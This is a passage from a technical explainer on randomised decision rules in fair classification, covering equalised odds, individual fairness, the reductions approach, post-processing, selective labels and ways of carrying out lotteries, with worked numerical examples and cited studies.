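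When detention rates must be equal, each group has a risk cut-off that exactly the required share of its members exceeds, and detaining those people prevents the most crime. When false positive rates must be equal, suppose a rule detains some low-risk defendants while releasing others at higher risk. The court can release the low-risk defendants and detain higher-risk ones until the number of wrongful detentions is the same as before. It then detains more people who would have committed a violent crime, so the original rule was not the best.

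*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers diabetes screening based on age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity, where screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. A single cut-off at that level screens about 85% of people, but at different rates in different groups. To equalise the rates, a clinic would have to lower the cut-off for White patients to about 1%. This change doesn't require a lottery, but the clinic would screen White patients with risks between 1% and 1.5%, for whom it expects screening to do more harm than good.

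Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their density assumption relatively weak, because smoothing any distribution of scores by a tiny amount satisfies it. But smoothing can itself act as a lottery. In the example above, everyone in group A scores 0.75. If the designer adds a tiny random number to each score and accepts everyone above 0.75, a random half of the group gets in. The assumption removes the need for a lottery only when the small differences between scores are real. The COMPAS tool that Corbett-Davies and colleagues discuss gives defendants whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so a court that saw only those scores would generally need a lottery to equalise detention rates exactly.

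Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, explicitly use such noise as their source of randomness. They note that it can give two people with the same covariates different decisions, and that a designer who objects can drop the noise and accept approximately equal rates.

The second way is to put a price on inequality instead of forbidding it. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, need no density assumption. With a price λ on the difference in acceptance rates, their rule accepts a person with covariates x when

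η(x) − c − λ × (h(x) − c′) > 0

Here η(x) is the score, c is the ordinary cut-off (one half with 0-1 loss), h(x) is the probability that the person belongs to the group that the designer wants to accept less often, and c′ is a constant. The cut-off thus rises with h(x). If the rule may use group identity, h(x) is always 0 or 1, so each group has one cut-off. If it may not use group identity, the cut-off varies from person to person. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends these individual cut-offs to several protected characteristics at once.

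The rule is deterministic except where the expression is exactly zero, and there any decision is equally good. With coarse data, whether the constraint is met can depend on how these ties are broken. In the example with 800 people, c and c′ are both one half, and the expression for group A is 0.25 − 0.5λ. The rule accepts all of group A when λ is slightly below 0.5 and none of it when λ is slightly above, while accepting half of group D in both cases. The acceptance rates are equal only at λ = 0.5, and only if the designer breaks the tie by accepting exactly half of group A.

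Menon and Williamson therefore allow the best rule under an exact constraint to be randomised. A designer who penalises violations instead of enforcing the constraint exactly can always use a deterministic rule, but in this example no penalty would then lead to equal acceptance rates.

### Equalised odds

Equalised odds often requires randomisation even with fine-grained scores, unless the designer accepts rules that are hard to defend. The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no predictions.

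Suppose a predictor has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in group A, and rates of 0.4 and 0.7 in group B. (The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate.) Hardt and colleagues adjust the predictions after training, using only the prediction and the person's group. The adjusted rule has four acceptance probabilities, one for each combination of prediction and group.

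The predictor is better for group A on both counts, and no adjustment can give group B the rates 0.2 and 0.8. The designer can make group A's rates worse, however. If the rule keeps group A's positive predictions with probability 0.8 and turns its negative predictions into acceptances with probability 0.3, the rates become

false positive rate = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4

true positive rate = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7

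These are group B's rates, so the rule satisfies equalised odds. If half of each group is of type 1, group A's error rises from 0.20 to 0.35 while group B's stays at 0.35, which is levelling down, as in the previous section.

Hardt and colleagues describe the method geometrically. On a graph of the true and false positive rates, the points that can be reached by adjusting one group's predictions fill a four-sided figure. Its corners are the predictor's own rates, the rates of the same predictor with every decision reversed, (0, 0) for accepting nobody and (1, 1) for accepting everybody. A rule satisfies equalised odds if both groups are at the same point, which must lie in both figures. Finding the best such point is a linear programme in four unknowns.

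Here group B's region of achievable error rates lies entirely inside group A's, so only group A's decisions need to be randomised. The best rule also depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. If a false positive is weighted more than 1.75 times as heavily as a false negative, the best rule that satisfies the constraint accepts nobody.

The method can also make both groups worse off. Suppose that the false positive and true positive rates are 0.1 and 0.5 in group A, and 0.4 and 0.8 in group B. Both groups have an error of 0.30, so comparing errors alone would not reveal that the predictor gives too few positive predictions in group A and too many in group B. The best rates the two groups can share are 0.31 and 0.62. To reach them, the rule changes 23% of group A's negative predictions to positive and 23% of group B's positive predictions to negative, which raises both errors to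 0.35.

Both examples use two randomised cells. In the first, both cells are in group A, and in the second, each group has one. This matches the earlier count of one randomised cell for each binding requirement.

Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, object that such lotteries throw away information the designer has, treat people within a group unequally by chance and help nobody. They propose collecting more information about the people who are harder to classify. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in a rule that can be no better than the predictions for the worst-served group, because it gives the decision-maker a reason to improve those predictions.

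### Cut-offs, coins and bands of scores

Many predictors give a score instead of a yes or no. Lowering the cut-off traces each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. If the curves are continuous, a separate cut-off for each group is enough for equal opportunity, because every true positive rate lies on both curves. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same false and true positive rates, which deterministic cut-offs can achieve only where the curves meet. If they meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only deterministic cut-off rules that comply are accepting nobody and accepting everybody.

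For example, let the scores be accurate and spread evenly, from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.25 to 0.75 in group B. Half of each group is of type 1, but the scores are more informative about group A, whose curve lies above group B's everywhere between the ends. The best cut-off is 0.5 for both groups. It gives group B a false positive rate of 0.375 and a true positive rate of 0.625, and group A rates of 0.25 and 0.75. No single cut-off for group A produces group B's rates.

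Hardt and colleagues solve this by drawing group A's cut-off at random from two values. The following rules for group A all produce group B's rates, and all raise group A's error from 0.25 to 0.375:

| Rule for group A | Who gets in |
|---|---|
| Coin between cut-offs of 0.146 and 0.854 | Everyone above 0.854, and half of those between the cut-offs |
| Two bands | Everyone from 0.25 to 0.5 and everyone above 0.75 |
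| One band | Everyone from 0.375 to 0.875 |

A coin toss determines the decision for 71% of group A, and no other choice of random cut-offs would leave fewer people to chance. The bands need no randomisation, because the expected loss depends only on the two rates, and each rate depends only on how many people of each type the rule accepts. If the scores are fine enough, there is always a set of scores that contains the required number of people of each type, by the theorem on eliminating randomisation.

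Neither band rule consistently favours people with higher scores. The two-band rule rejects someone with a score of 0.6 and accepts someone with a score of 0.3, and the one-band rule rejects the people with the highest scores. The randomised rule never gives a person with a higher score a smaller chance of acceptance. In this example, a designer who wants that property together with equalised odds has to randomise, however fine the scores are.

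Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the best possible estimate of a person's type, the best rule under equalised odds needs only the score and the group, so using the underlying covariates instead of the score would not help.

Cut-offs are enough when the curves cross at a useful point or coincide. Hardt and colleagues construct a case in which one group's scores are the other's shifted by a constant, so cut-offs that differ by that constant give both groups the same rates.

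Xian and Zhao reach the same result by adding noise to the scores. Equalising acceptance rates requires only enough noise to break ties, which can be tiny. For equalised odds, their method increases the noise for the group with the better curve until its scores are no more informative than the other group's.

### Similar treatment of similar people

All the constraints so far compare groups. Dwork and colleagues compare individuals, and their condition rules out sharp cut-offs directly. It starts from a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which measures how different they are for the purpose of the decision. A rule must give them probability distributions over decisions that differ by no more than that distance. With two decisions and the simplest measure of difference, this means

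|a(x) − a(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If a clinic enrols everyone with a reading of at least 50, patients with readings of 49.9 and 50 have enrolment chances of 0 and 1. This rule violates the condition unless the distance between the patients is at least 1, the greatest possible difference in treatment. A rule that complies can only raise the chance of enrolment gradually. The clinic can always comply by giving everyone the same chance.

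Dwork and colleagues find the best rule by minimising the expected loss subject to one such inequality for each pair of people, which is again a linear programme. Suppose that in case 2 of the screening test the distance between neighbouring results is 0.5 and the groups are equally large. The best rule then enrols everyone with a high result, half of those with a middle result and nobody with a low result. The same coin toss equalised the group errors, but here it is used for a different reason. If the distance between neighbouring results is only 0.25, the best rule enrols people with low, middle and high results with probabilities 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average error rises from 0.18 to 0.325.

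Finer covariates increase the need for a lottery here, whereas they reduce it under equal acceptance rates. The more precisely the clinic can measure people, the more pairs of nearly identical patients there are on opposite sides of any cut-off. Because the constraint applies to every pair, the rule may have to randomise in many cells instead of one or two.

Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter measure, which limits the ratio of two people's chances instead of the difference between them. If one person has no chance of enrolment, nobody at a finite distance from them can have any. A clinic that used this measure with finite distances would have to either make the same decision about everyone or randomise for every patient.

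The main difficulty is obtaining a suitable distance. Dwork and colleagues describe this as among the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose the distance, and that it should be open to public debate.

Treating similar people similarly limits differences between groups only if the groups themselves are similar. Dwork and colleagues show that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest possible gap in acceptance rates equals the earthmover distance between the groups. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance that people in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. In the screening test with different shares of results, 15% of red people would have to move from low to middle and 15% from high to middle. Neighbouring results are 0.5 apart, so the earthmover distance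 is 0.15, and the acceptance rates under a rule that complies can differ by at most 15 percentage points.

If the groups are far apart, accepting them at equal rates conflicts with treating similar people similarly. Meeting both conditions may force the rule to treat nearly everyone alike, regardless of need. Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring similar treatment within each group but relaxing that requirement between groups. Their procedure matches each member of the smaller group to a lottery over members of the larger one, chosen to keep the distances small, and gives that person the average treatment of those matches.

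Rules that equalise group rates can also violate the condition. In the example with 800 people, the equal-acceptance rule gives people with x1 a 50% chance of acceptance in group A and a 100% chance in group D, although those in group A are more likely to be of type 1.

### Random cut-offs when people respond to the rule

Zuo and Khalili, in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, apply the idea of similar treatment to people who change their covariates to get a better decision. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a score of at least 0.6, and raising a score by more than 0.1 costs an applicant more than the loan is worth. An applicant at 0.51 will raise their score to 0.6 and get the loan, while one at 0.49 will not try. Outcomes now jump at an initial score of 0.5 instead of 0.6, and costs jump there too, because the applicant at 0.51 pays for the improvement and the one at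 0.49 pays nothing. Zuo and Khalili prove that, under mild conditions on the score, any useful fixed cut-off violates similar treatment in both outcomes and costs.

A bank can treat applicants with similar scores more alike by drawing the cut-off at random from a distribution whose density stays below a limit. If it draws the cut-off evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, the density is 2.5, and two applicants whose scores differ by 0.01 have chances of a loan that differ by at most 0.025. A lower limit makes their treatment more alike but requires the cut-off to vary more. Zuo and Khalili divide the possible cut-offs into bins and use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution within the limit.

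They tested this on two datasets, measuring unfairness as the largest difference in expected outcome between any two people, divided by the distance between them. On 5,000 credit scores simulated from published distributions for Black and non-Hispanic White people, random cut-offs reduced unfairness from 4.42 to 0.10. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. The loss in F1 score was much larger when predicting which of 18,692 law students would pass the bar exam. Even the mildest limit reduced the score from 0.680 to 0.587, and the strictest reduced it to 0.545.

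Treating similar individuals alike did not reliably narrow the gap between groups. In the credit data, the gap in acceptance rates stayed at about 0.355 whatever the limit. When Zuo and Khalili added a constraint on that gap, it fell to 0.05, but the F1 score fell to 0.756. Two fixed cut-offs, one for each group, gave a gap of 0.115 and an F1 score of 0.857.

The guarantee also applies only to applicants' chances before the bank draws a cut-off. In the cost formula, each person responds to the cut-off actually drawn. Once applicants know it, those who can just reach it and those who fall just short again face very different outcomes.

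## Learning a randomised rule from data

The calculations so far assumed that the clinic knows the share of people in need in every cell. In practice it must estimate those shares from records of past patients. It can do this by counting the patients in each cell when there are only three test results, but with forty covariates almost every patient is in a cell of their own. The clinic then runs a learning algorithm that picks a model from a limited class, such as logistic regressions or decision trees. The error pairs of such a class can have the kind of dent described earlier, and randomising between models fills it in.

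### What weighted training misses

Suppose the class contains only three models and the groups are equally large.

| Model | Red error | Blue error | Average error | Blue error minus red error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.25 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The clinic wants the two errors to be within 0.05 of each other, and only model 2 meets that limit. But most learning algorithms minimise a sum of losses over people, so the clinic can influence which model they choose only by changing how much each person's mistake counts. No weighting selects model 2, just as no weighting selected the middle rule in the earlier example with three rules. Model 1 has the lowest weighted error when red errors get more than a third of the total weight, and model 3 does when they get less, so the clinic ends up with a gap of 0.20 or 0.10.

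Tossing a coin to choose between models 1 and 3 gives errors of (0.20, 0.25). The gap is 0.05, and both groups have lower errors than under model 2. An algorithm that penalised the size of the gap could find model 2, but this penalty is not a sum of losses over people, and model 2 would still be worse than the coin toss.

### The reductions method

In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues turned the search for the best mixture into a series of ordinary weighted training problems. Their method handles any limit that is linear in group averages, including equalised odds and limits on group differences in error or acceptance rates. It cannot handle calibration, because calibration concerns the people who receive a given prediction, and that set changes with the model.

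The method starts by adding the limits to the objective, which gives a function called the Lagrangian. For the clinic's limit of 0.05 it is

L = average error + λ₁ × (e_b − e_r − 0.05) + λ₂ × (e_r − e_b − 0.05)

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties for breaking the limit in each direction. They cannot be negative, and their sum cannot exceed a chosen bound B. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a mixture of models to make L small and the other chooses multipliers to make it large. If the mixture breaks a limit, the second player can increase L by raising that limit's multiplier. At the equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and if B is large enough, the first player's mixture is the most accurate one that respects the limits.

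The algorithm approaches the equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly:

1. Keep a running total θ for each limit, starting at zero, and set each multiplier to B × exp(θ) / (1 + the sum of exp(θ) over all limits).
2. Train the model that minimises L at these multipliers. L is linear in the mixture, so a single model is always among the best replies.
3. For each limit, multiply the amount by which this model exceeds it by a step size η, and add the result to θ. The amount is negative if the model is within the limit.
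4. Average all the models trained so far, counting repeats. This mixture is the current answer.
5. Stop if neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from the average of their past choices. Otherwise return to step 1.

In the example, step 2 is the weighted training described above. Apart from a constant, L is (½ − λ) times the red error plus (½ + λ) times the blue error, where λ = λ₁ − λ₂. The best reply therefore switches from model 1 to model 3 when λ passes 1/6.

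With B = 1 and η = 1, λ starts at 0 and the best reply is model 1, which breaks the limit by 0.15. This raises λ to 0.13, where the best reply is still model 1, and then to 0.25, where it is model 3. Model 3 has a gap in the opposite direction, so λ starts to fall. Over ten rounds the best replies are models 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 3, 3, 1, 3 and 1. Models 1 and 3 each appear five times, so the current answer is the fair coin found above. Model 2 never appears because every round solves a weighted problem, and averaging the replies gives the points between models 1 and 3.

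A learning algorithm works with individual records, so the multipliers must be converted into a cost for each person. Suppose the limit concerns acceptance rates, the groups are equally large, and the current multipliers add 0.2 to the cost of accepting a red person and subtract 0.2 for a blue person. Rejecting a red person of type 1 costs 1 and accepting them costs 0.2, so the algorithm trains on that record with the label "accept" and a weight of 0.8. A red person of type 0 gets the label "reject" and a weight of 1.2. For blue people, the weights are 1.2 for type 1 and 0.8 for type 0. If the added cost exceeds 1, the label for a red person of type 1 changes to "reject". Any learner that accepts weighted records can do this step, and the resulting rule can make decisions without using a person's group.

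### Its guarantee and results

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for most common classes of models, the true error of the learned mixture exceeds that of the best mixture within the limits by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of training records. A group's acceptance rate can break its limit by an amount of order 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of records from that group, so sampling error is about ten times larger for a group with 100 records than for one with 10,000.

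The number of rounds the theory requires is much less practical. With two groups, a limit on acceptance rates, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the bound is about 26 million rounds, and even then the mixture may exceed the limit on the training data by about 0.10. Both figures are worst cases, and the method needs far fewer rounds in experiments.

Agarwal and colleagues tested it on four datasets: the incomes of 48,842 adults, the COMPAS reoffending records of 7,918 defendants, the bar exam results of 20,649 law students and 60,420 Dutch census records on occupations. They trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees on three quarters of each dataset and tested on the rest. Within statistical uncertainty, the mixtures did as well as or better than every method they were compared with. Relabelling the training data often gave both a higher error and a larger gap than necessary, and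 reweighting the data once often left a substantial gap. Adjusting the predictions after training, as Hardt and colleagues do, made the gap indistinguishable from zero but sometimes led to more errors than a mixture with the same gap.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a deterministic version that trains one model for each setting of the multipliers on a grid and keeps the best. On the training data this sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps, as one would expect from the three-model example, but on the test data it came very close to the mixtures. The advantage of mixing can therefore be too small to see when the class is rich and the test set is limited. A grid is practical only for a few groups, because with four groups it needs three dimensions for equal acceptance rates and six for equalised odds.

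Other researchers have since extended the game to large collections of subgroups and to overlapping groups, and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends it to decisions with more than two options.

### Adjusting a trained score

Post-processing trains the predictors once and changes only how the clinic turns their output into decisions, whereas the reductions method trains a new model in every round. Xian and Zhao's post-processing algorithm, LinearPost, first trains two ordinary predictors, one for the outcome and one for the group (or, for equalised odds, for the group and outcome together). It then solves a linear programme on a second set of records, which need no outcomes because the algorithm uses the predictions instead. The solution gives an offset for each decision and group, and the final rule picks the decision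 with the lowest predicted loss after adding the offsets.

When the rule is not allowed to use a person's group, the cut-off depends on the person's chance of being in each group, as in Menon and Williamson's rule. If the offsets amount to a cut-off of 0.6 for red people and 0.4 for blue people, someone with a 75% chance of being red faces a cut-off of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55.

The offsets do not determine how to divide people for whom two decisions tie, so Xian and Zhao add the random noise described earlier. They draw it before solving the programme and again whenever they apply the rule. The noise is at most one ten-thousandth of the typical loss, so with two decisions it raises the error by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

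Xian and Zhao compared LinearPost with other methods on four datasets, the largest with 1.66 million census records, in the setting where the rule cannot use group membership. In most cases, LinearPost gave the best trade-off among the post-processing methods. The reductions method, which they ran for 50 rounds on the problems with two options, could reach higher accuracy but took the longest to run. In most cases, methods that act during training could not make the gaps as small as post-processing could. They suggest that this is due to optimisation, since LinearPost solves its linear programme exactly, while the game in the reductions method may still be far from equilibrium after 50 rounds.

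This differs from what Agarwal and colleagues found, but they compared their method with an older form of post-processing. Theory also does not settle whether post-processing does better or worse. Xian and Zhao cite cases constructed by Woodworth and colleagues in which post-processing does worse because the model class is too limited. They also cite a study of real data by Cruz and Hardt in which it does better.

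### What is lost by making the rule deterministic

Zhang and colleagues offer both approaches for problems with several options, such as sorting people into five income bands. They make the best rule easier to compute by adding a small reward for randomness. Each option then gets a probability proportional to exp(β/τ), where β is the option's score after the fairness adjustment and τ is a small number called the temperature. If there are two options and their scores differ by 0.1, the better one gets a probability of 88% at τ = 0.05 and 99.3% at τ = 0.02. The rule therefore randomises noticeably only for people whose best options have nearly equal scores.

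The deterministic version of the post-processing method picks the option with the highest probability. For the training method, it is one last model trained at the final multipliers. The experiments compared the randomised and deterministic versions on US incomes (Adult and ACSIncome), Brazilian exam scores (ENEM) and photographs of faces (CelebA), with a limit of 0.001 on differences in the rates at which groups receive each option. The table shows averages over three runs on test data. The gap is the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate.

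| Dataset and method | Accuracy, randomised | Accuracy, deterministic | Gap, randomised | Gap, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, in training | 82.82% | 82.74% | 0.0046 | 0.0042 |
| Adult, post-processing | 83.16% | 83.25% | 0.0054 | 0.0065 |
| ENEM, in training | 29.58% | 29.45% | 0.0187 | 0.0293 |
| ENEM, post-processing | 27.52% | 27.65% | 0.0057 | 0.0074 |
| ACSIncome, in training | 46.99% | 47.13% | 0.0259 | 0.0332 |
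| ACSIncome, post-processing | 44.31% | 44.42% | 0.0553 | 0.0586 |
| CelebA, in training | 71.51% | 72.41% | 0.0160 | 0.0169 |
| CelebA, post-processing | 73.83% | 73.96% | 0.0171 | 0.0183 |

The deterministic version has a larger gap in seven of the eight comparisons and higher accuracy in six. Most of the differences are tiny. The largest increase in the gap, on the Brazilian exam data, is about one percentage point. This fits the earlier results on fine covariates, which leave few people close to a tie. The loss could be far larger with coarse covariates, such as a clinic's test with only three possible results.

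### When only accepted people reveal their outcomes

Learning gives another reason to randomise, unrelated to groups. All the methods above need records of outcomes, but a bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants them a loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that it can stop a deterministic rule from improving.

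Suppose that in case 2 of the screening test the clinic can learn whether someone needed the programme only by enrolling them. It starts with rule 001 because earlier doctors believed that few people with a middle result need a place. Under this rule, every new record comes from someone with a high result. The clinic could collect a million records without learning that 90% of blue people with a middle result need the programme, and the blue error would stay at 0.26 when it could be 0.10.

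Kilbertus and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the first rule is stricter than the best one, and the learner changes its rule only when there are mistakes among the people it accepted. If there are none, the learner never accepts anyone it previously rejected, so it never reaches the best rule, even though the best rule is deterministic.

A simulation using US credit scores illustrates the problem. A bank profits if at least 70% of its loans are repaid, and 80% of its applicants are White and 20% Black. From a sample of 10,000 applicants, it first lends to everyone above some cut-off between 500 and 800. It then fits a logistic regression to the repayment records and lends according to the model. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was essentially useless, and more records would not have helped. Lower cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules,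 because the model then had a wide enough range of scores to extrapolate from.

The remedy is what Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy, which gives everyone some chance of acceptance. To correct for the unequal chances, the learner weights each accepted person by one divided by their probability of acceptance. Of every 1,000 blue patients, 200 have a middle result. If the clinic enrols 10% of people with a middle result by lottery, it enrols about 20 of these 200, and about 18 of the 20 turn out to need the programme. Each enrolled person counts ten times, so the clinic estimates that 180 of the 200 need it.

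If the clinic explores by also enrolling a random 10% of people with a low result, its errors while it is learning are higher than under rule 001. They rise from 0.16 to 0.196 for red people and from 0.26 to 0.276 for blue people. Enrolling a smaller percentage would raise the errors less but make the clinic's estimate less reliable. At 1%, the clinic would enrol about two of those 200 blue people and count each of them a hundred times, so its estimate would vary widely.

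According to Fang and colleagues, weighting by acceptance rates estimated from the data leads to better rules on average than weighting by the known probabilities. If the 10% lottery happened to enrol 24 of the 200 people, counting each of them ten times would give 240 people in a cell of 200. Using the actual rate of 12% brings the total back to 200.

Randomising for everyone may also be wasteful. Kilbertus and colleagues propose a "semi-logistic" policy, which accepts everyone with a favourable prediction from the current model and uses a lottery only for the rest. They tested it on the COMPAS data, with release as the decision that reveals the outcome, and updated the rule 200 times. Deterministic rules did slightly better at first, but after about 100 updates the exploring policies had higher accumulated benefit and smaller differences between the groups' release rates. They treated the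 recorded outcomes as the truth, although those records probably suffer from selective labels themselves.

A lottery used for exploration differs from one that balances group errors, because the clinic can shrink it as evidence accumulates and may end with a deterministic rule. Exploration also does not strictly require chance. Kilbertus and colleagues note that accepting every tenth person would work too.

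How long to explore depends on the aim. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), which ignores differences between people to simplify the problem, finds that exploring policies are best under one objective but not when the decision-maker maximises a discounted total reward. Discounting reduces the value of information that is useful only later.

In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), decisions also change the population over time. The paper proves that naive solutions do not guarantee fairness, and it corrects the fairness measured on observed outcomes by estimating the bias of a model that predicts the missing ones. In partly simulated environments, its algorithm's results were close to those of one with access to every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers people who respond to the published model, and uses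 the covariates of rejected people to correct for their missing outcomes. Missing outcomes also make a rule harder to evaluate. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares an exploring algorithm for screening CVs with a firm's own practice, but the firm's records contain no interview outcomes for applicants it did not interview.

### How learned rules fail

A rule that meets its limit on the training records can exceed it on new people. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 0.001, but the gaps on test data in the table above are 4 to 59 times as large. Chance explains part of this. If a rule accepts half of a group, the acceptance rate in a sample of 400 members typically varies by 2.5 percentage points, so a rule trained to a limit of 0.1 points is mostly fitting noise. A sign of this is that the gap on held-out records stops shrinking as the clinic tightens the limit. Xian and Zhao saw this at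 strict limits, where accuracy also fell faster.

The reductions method can add a new model in every round, so its mixture can contain far more models than it needs, and the clinic must store and check them all. The counting argument used earlier for cells also applies to models, so with m limits, some best mixture of the trained models uses at most m + 1 of them. The clinic can find it by solving a small linear programme for the models' probabilities. A cap on one gap needs at most two models, as in the three-model example, and equalised odds for two groups needs at most three. But if the rounds run out while one player could still gain more than ν, the trained models may not include the ones that the best mixture needs. Neither trimming the mixture nor replacing it with draws fixed in advance can fix that.

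Limited data about some groups makes both problems worse. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 0.05 on the gap in equalised odds and split the face photographs into more and more groups and classes. With two groups and four classes, their two methods reduced the gap from 0.146 to 0.059 and 0.056 and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. With eight groups and sixteen classes, the gap fell from 0.714 to only 0.348 and 0.260, and accuracy fell from 56% to 49% and 46%.

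Xian and Zhao prove that when a rule has to guess people's groups, errors in the group predictor can add directly to the gap. A tolerance of 0.05 with a predictor error of 0.05 (on their measure) could therefore mean a true gap of 0.10. Calibrating the predictor, so that its probabilities match the actual shares, helped in many of their tests but not all. The adjustment also holds only for the cut-offs the algorithm computed, so a bank that later changes its cut-off to make more loans has to repeat the post-processing.

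Selective labels can leave a group with no useful records in some score ranges. If an earlier rule rejected every blue applicant below a certain score, a model trained on the accepted applicants can look accurate and fair on held-out data, because those data also lack outcomes for the rejected applicants. Counting recorded outcomes by group and score range would reveal the gap.

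## Where to put the randomness

The group errors calculated so far are expected errors, which average over the rule's random draws. Patients experience the realised errors, which depend on how the clinic makes those draws. The clinic can draw separately for each person, make one draw that settles the rule for everyone, or alter some of the test results at random and apply a fixed rule to the altered results. Each cell can have the same enrolment probability under all three methods, so the expected errors can be the same too. The methods differ in how much the realised errors vary around the expected ones, in whether two people with the same result get the same decision, and in who controls the randomisation.

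### One draw for everyone, or one for each person

The rule that equalises the errors in case 1 enrols everyone with a middle or high result, and people with a low result with probability 3/8. If the clinic makes a single draw for everyone, it ends up using one of two deterministic rules:

| Rule drawn | Probability | Red error | Blue error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 (middle and high) | 5/8 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
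| 111 (everybody) | 3/8 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Average over the draw | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.075 |

The two groups have equal expected errors, but their realised errors always differ, because blue people have the higher error under one rule and red people under the other. The average realised gap is 0.075, larger than the 0.06 gap the clinic would get by always using rule 011. Rule 011 also makes fewer mistakes about both groups.

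The same problem arises whenever a single draw is used. The draw always selects a deterministic rule and its error pair, so a designer who judges the pair after the draw can do at least as well by choosing the best deterministic rule directly. In case 2, a single coin toss for all patients gives the worse-off group an error of 0.26 or 0.20, an average of 0.23, whereas rule 011 guarantees 0.20.

If the groups are large, separate draws bring the realised errors close to the expected ones. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, of whom 4,000 have a low result. Each low result leads to a draw that adds a variance of 3/8 × 5/8 to the number of mistakes, whether or not the person needs a place. The number of mistakes has a standard deviation of √(4,000 × 3/8 × 5/8), or about 31, which is about 0.003 of the group. The gap between the two groups' errors has a standard deviation of about 0.004 and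 exceeds 0.01 only about 2% of the time.

With 100 people in each group, the standard deviation is 0.03 for each group's error and 0.04 for the gap between them, so a small clinic that draws separately can still end the year with a noticeable gap.

The clinic could also make a new draw each working day and apply it to everyone who comes in that day. Over a year of 250 equally busy days, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.005, compared with 0.08 for one draw a year.

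The drawback of separate draws is that people with the same result can get different decisions, which never happens under a single draw. Two patients with low results would be treated differently in 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 of cases, or 47%.

### Repeat applicants

With separate draws, people can also improve their chances by trying again. A patient with a low result has a 3/8 chance of a place on the first attempt, a 61% chance over two attempts and a 76% chance over three. If everyone the clinic turned away came back once, the errors would be about 0.40 for red people and 0.36 for blue people instead of 0.32 for both.

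The problem is worse when people can easily try again. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, give the example of a spam filter that catches spam 99% of the time but makes a new random decision for each copy. A spammer who sends 300 copies of a message has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

The clinic can avoid this by fixing each person's draw in advance with a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same input. It would work as follows:

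1. Before seeing any patients, choose a secret key for this programme.
2. For each patient, combine the key with a permanent identifier, such as a health service number, and hash the combination.
3. Divide the hash by its largest possible value to get a number between 0 and 1.
4. Enrol the patient if this number is at most a(x).

Coming back now helps a patient only if the test result changes. The key has to be secret so that patients and staff can't work out the numbers beforehand. Each programme also needs its own key, or the same people would be unlucky every time. The identifier must be hard to change too. Cotter and colleagues point out that a spammer could still defeat a hashed filter by sending many versions of a message that differ only in spacing.

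Fixed draws make it possible to audit a lottery. If the clinic records each patient's result, enrolment probability and hashed number, an auditor with the key can recompute every decision and check that nobody drew again for a favoured patient.

Some lotteries need only one random number, which is easy to document. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) recommend systematic sampling for choosing a fixed number of applicants with given probabilities. The organiser lays the applicants' probabilities end to end on a line, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and selects whoever is at that point and at every whole unit after it. The Swiss National Science Foundation makes its lottery visible by drawing papers from a glass jar in public.

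### Replacing a randomised rule with a deterministic one

Hashing turns a randomised rule into a deterministic one. Cotter and colleagues studied how well such a replacement can reproduce the original. They required the two rules to match only on rates over many people, such as a group's acceptance or false positive rate, not for each person.

They prove that if a share p of people have identical covariates and the original rule accepts them with probability f, then for some choice of rate, every deterministic replacement differs from the original by at least p × min(f, 1 − f). In case 1, the low cell holds 40% of each group and f is 3/8, so this limit is 0.15. The limit is high because the rule uses only three test results. Adding a patient's identifier as a covariate puts everybody in a cell of their own, which makes p, and therefore the limit, tiny, even though the identifier has nothing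 to do with need.

The usual way to remove randomness is thresholding, which rounds each probability to 0 or 1. In case 1, this turns 3/8 into 0 and leaves the clinic with rule 011 and unequal errors. Finer covariates do not fix this. If a rule accepts everyone with probability 0.51, thresholding accepts everyone, however much their covariates differ.

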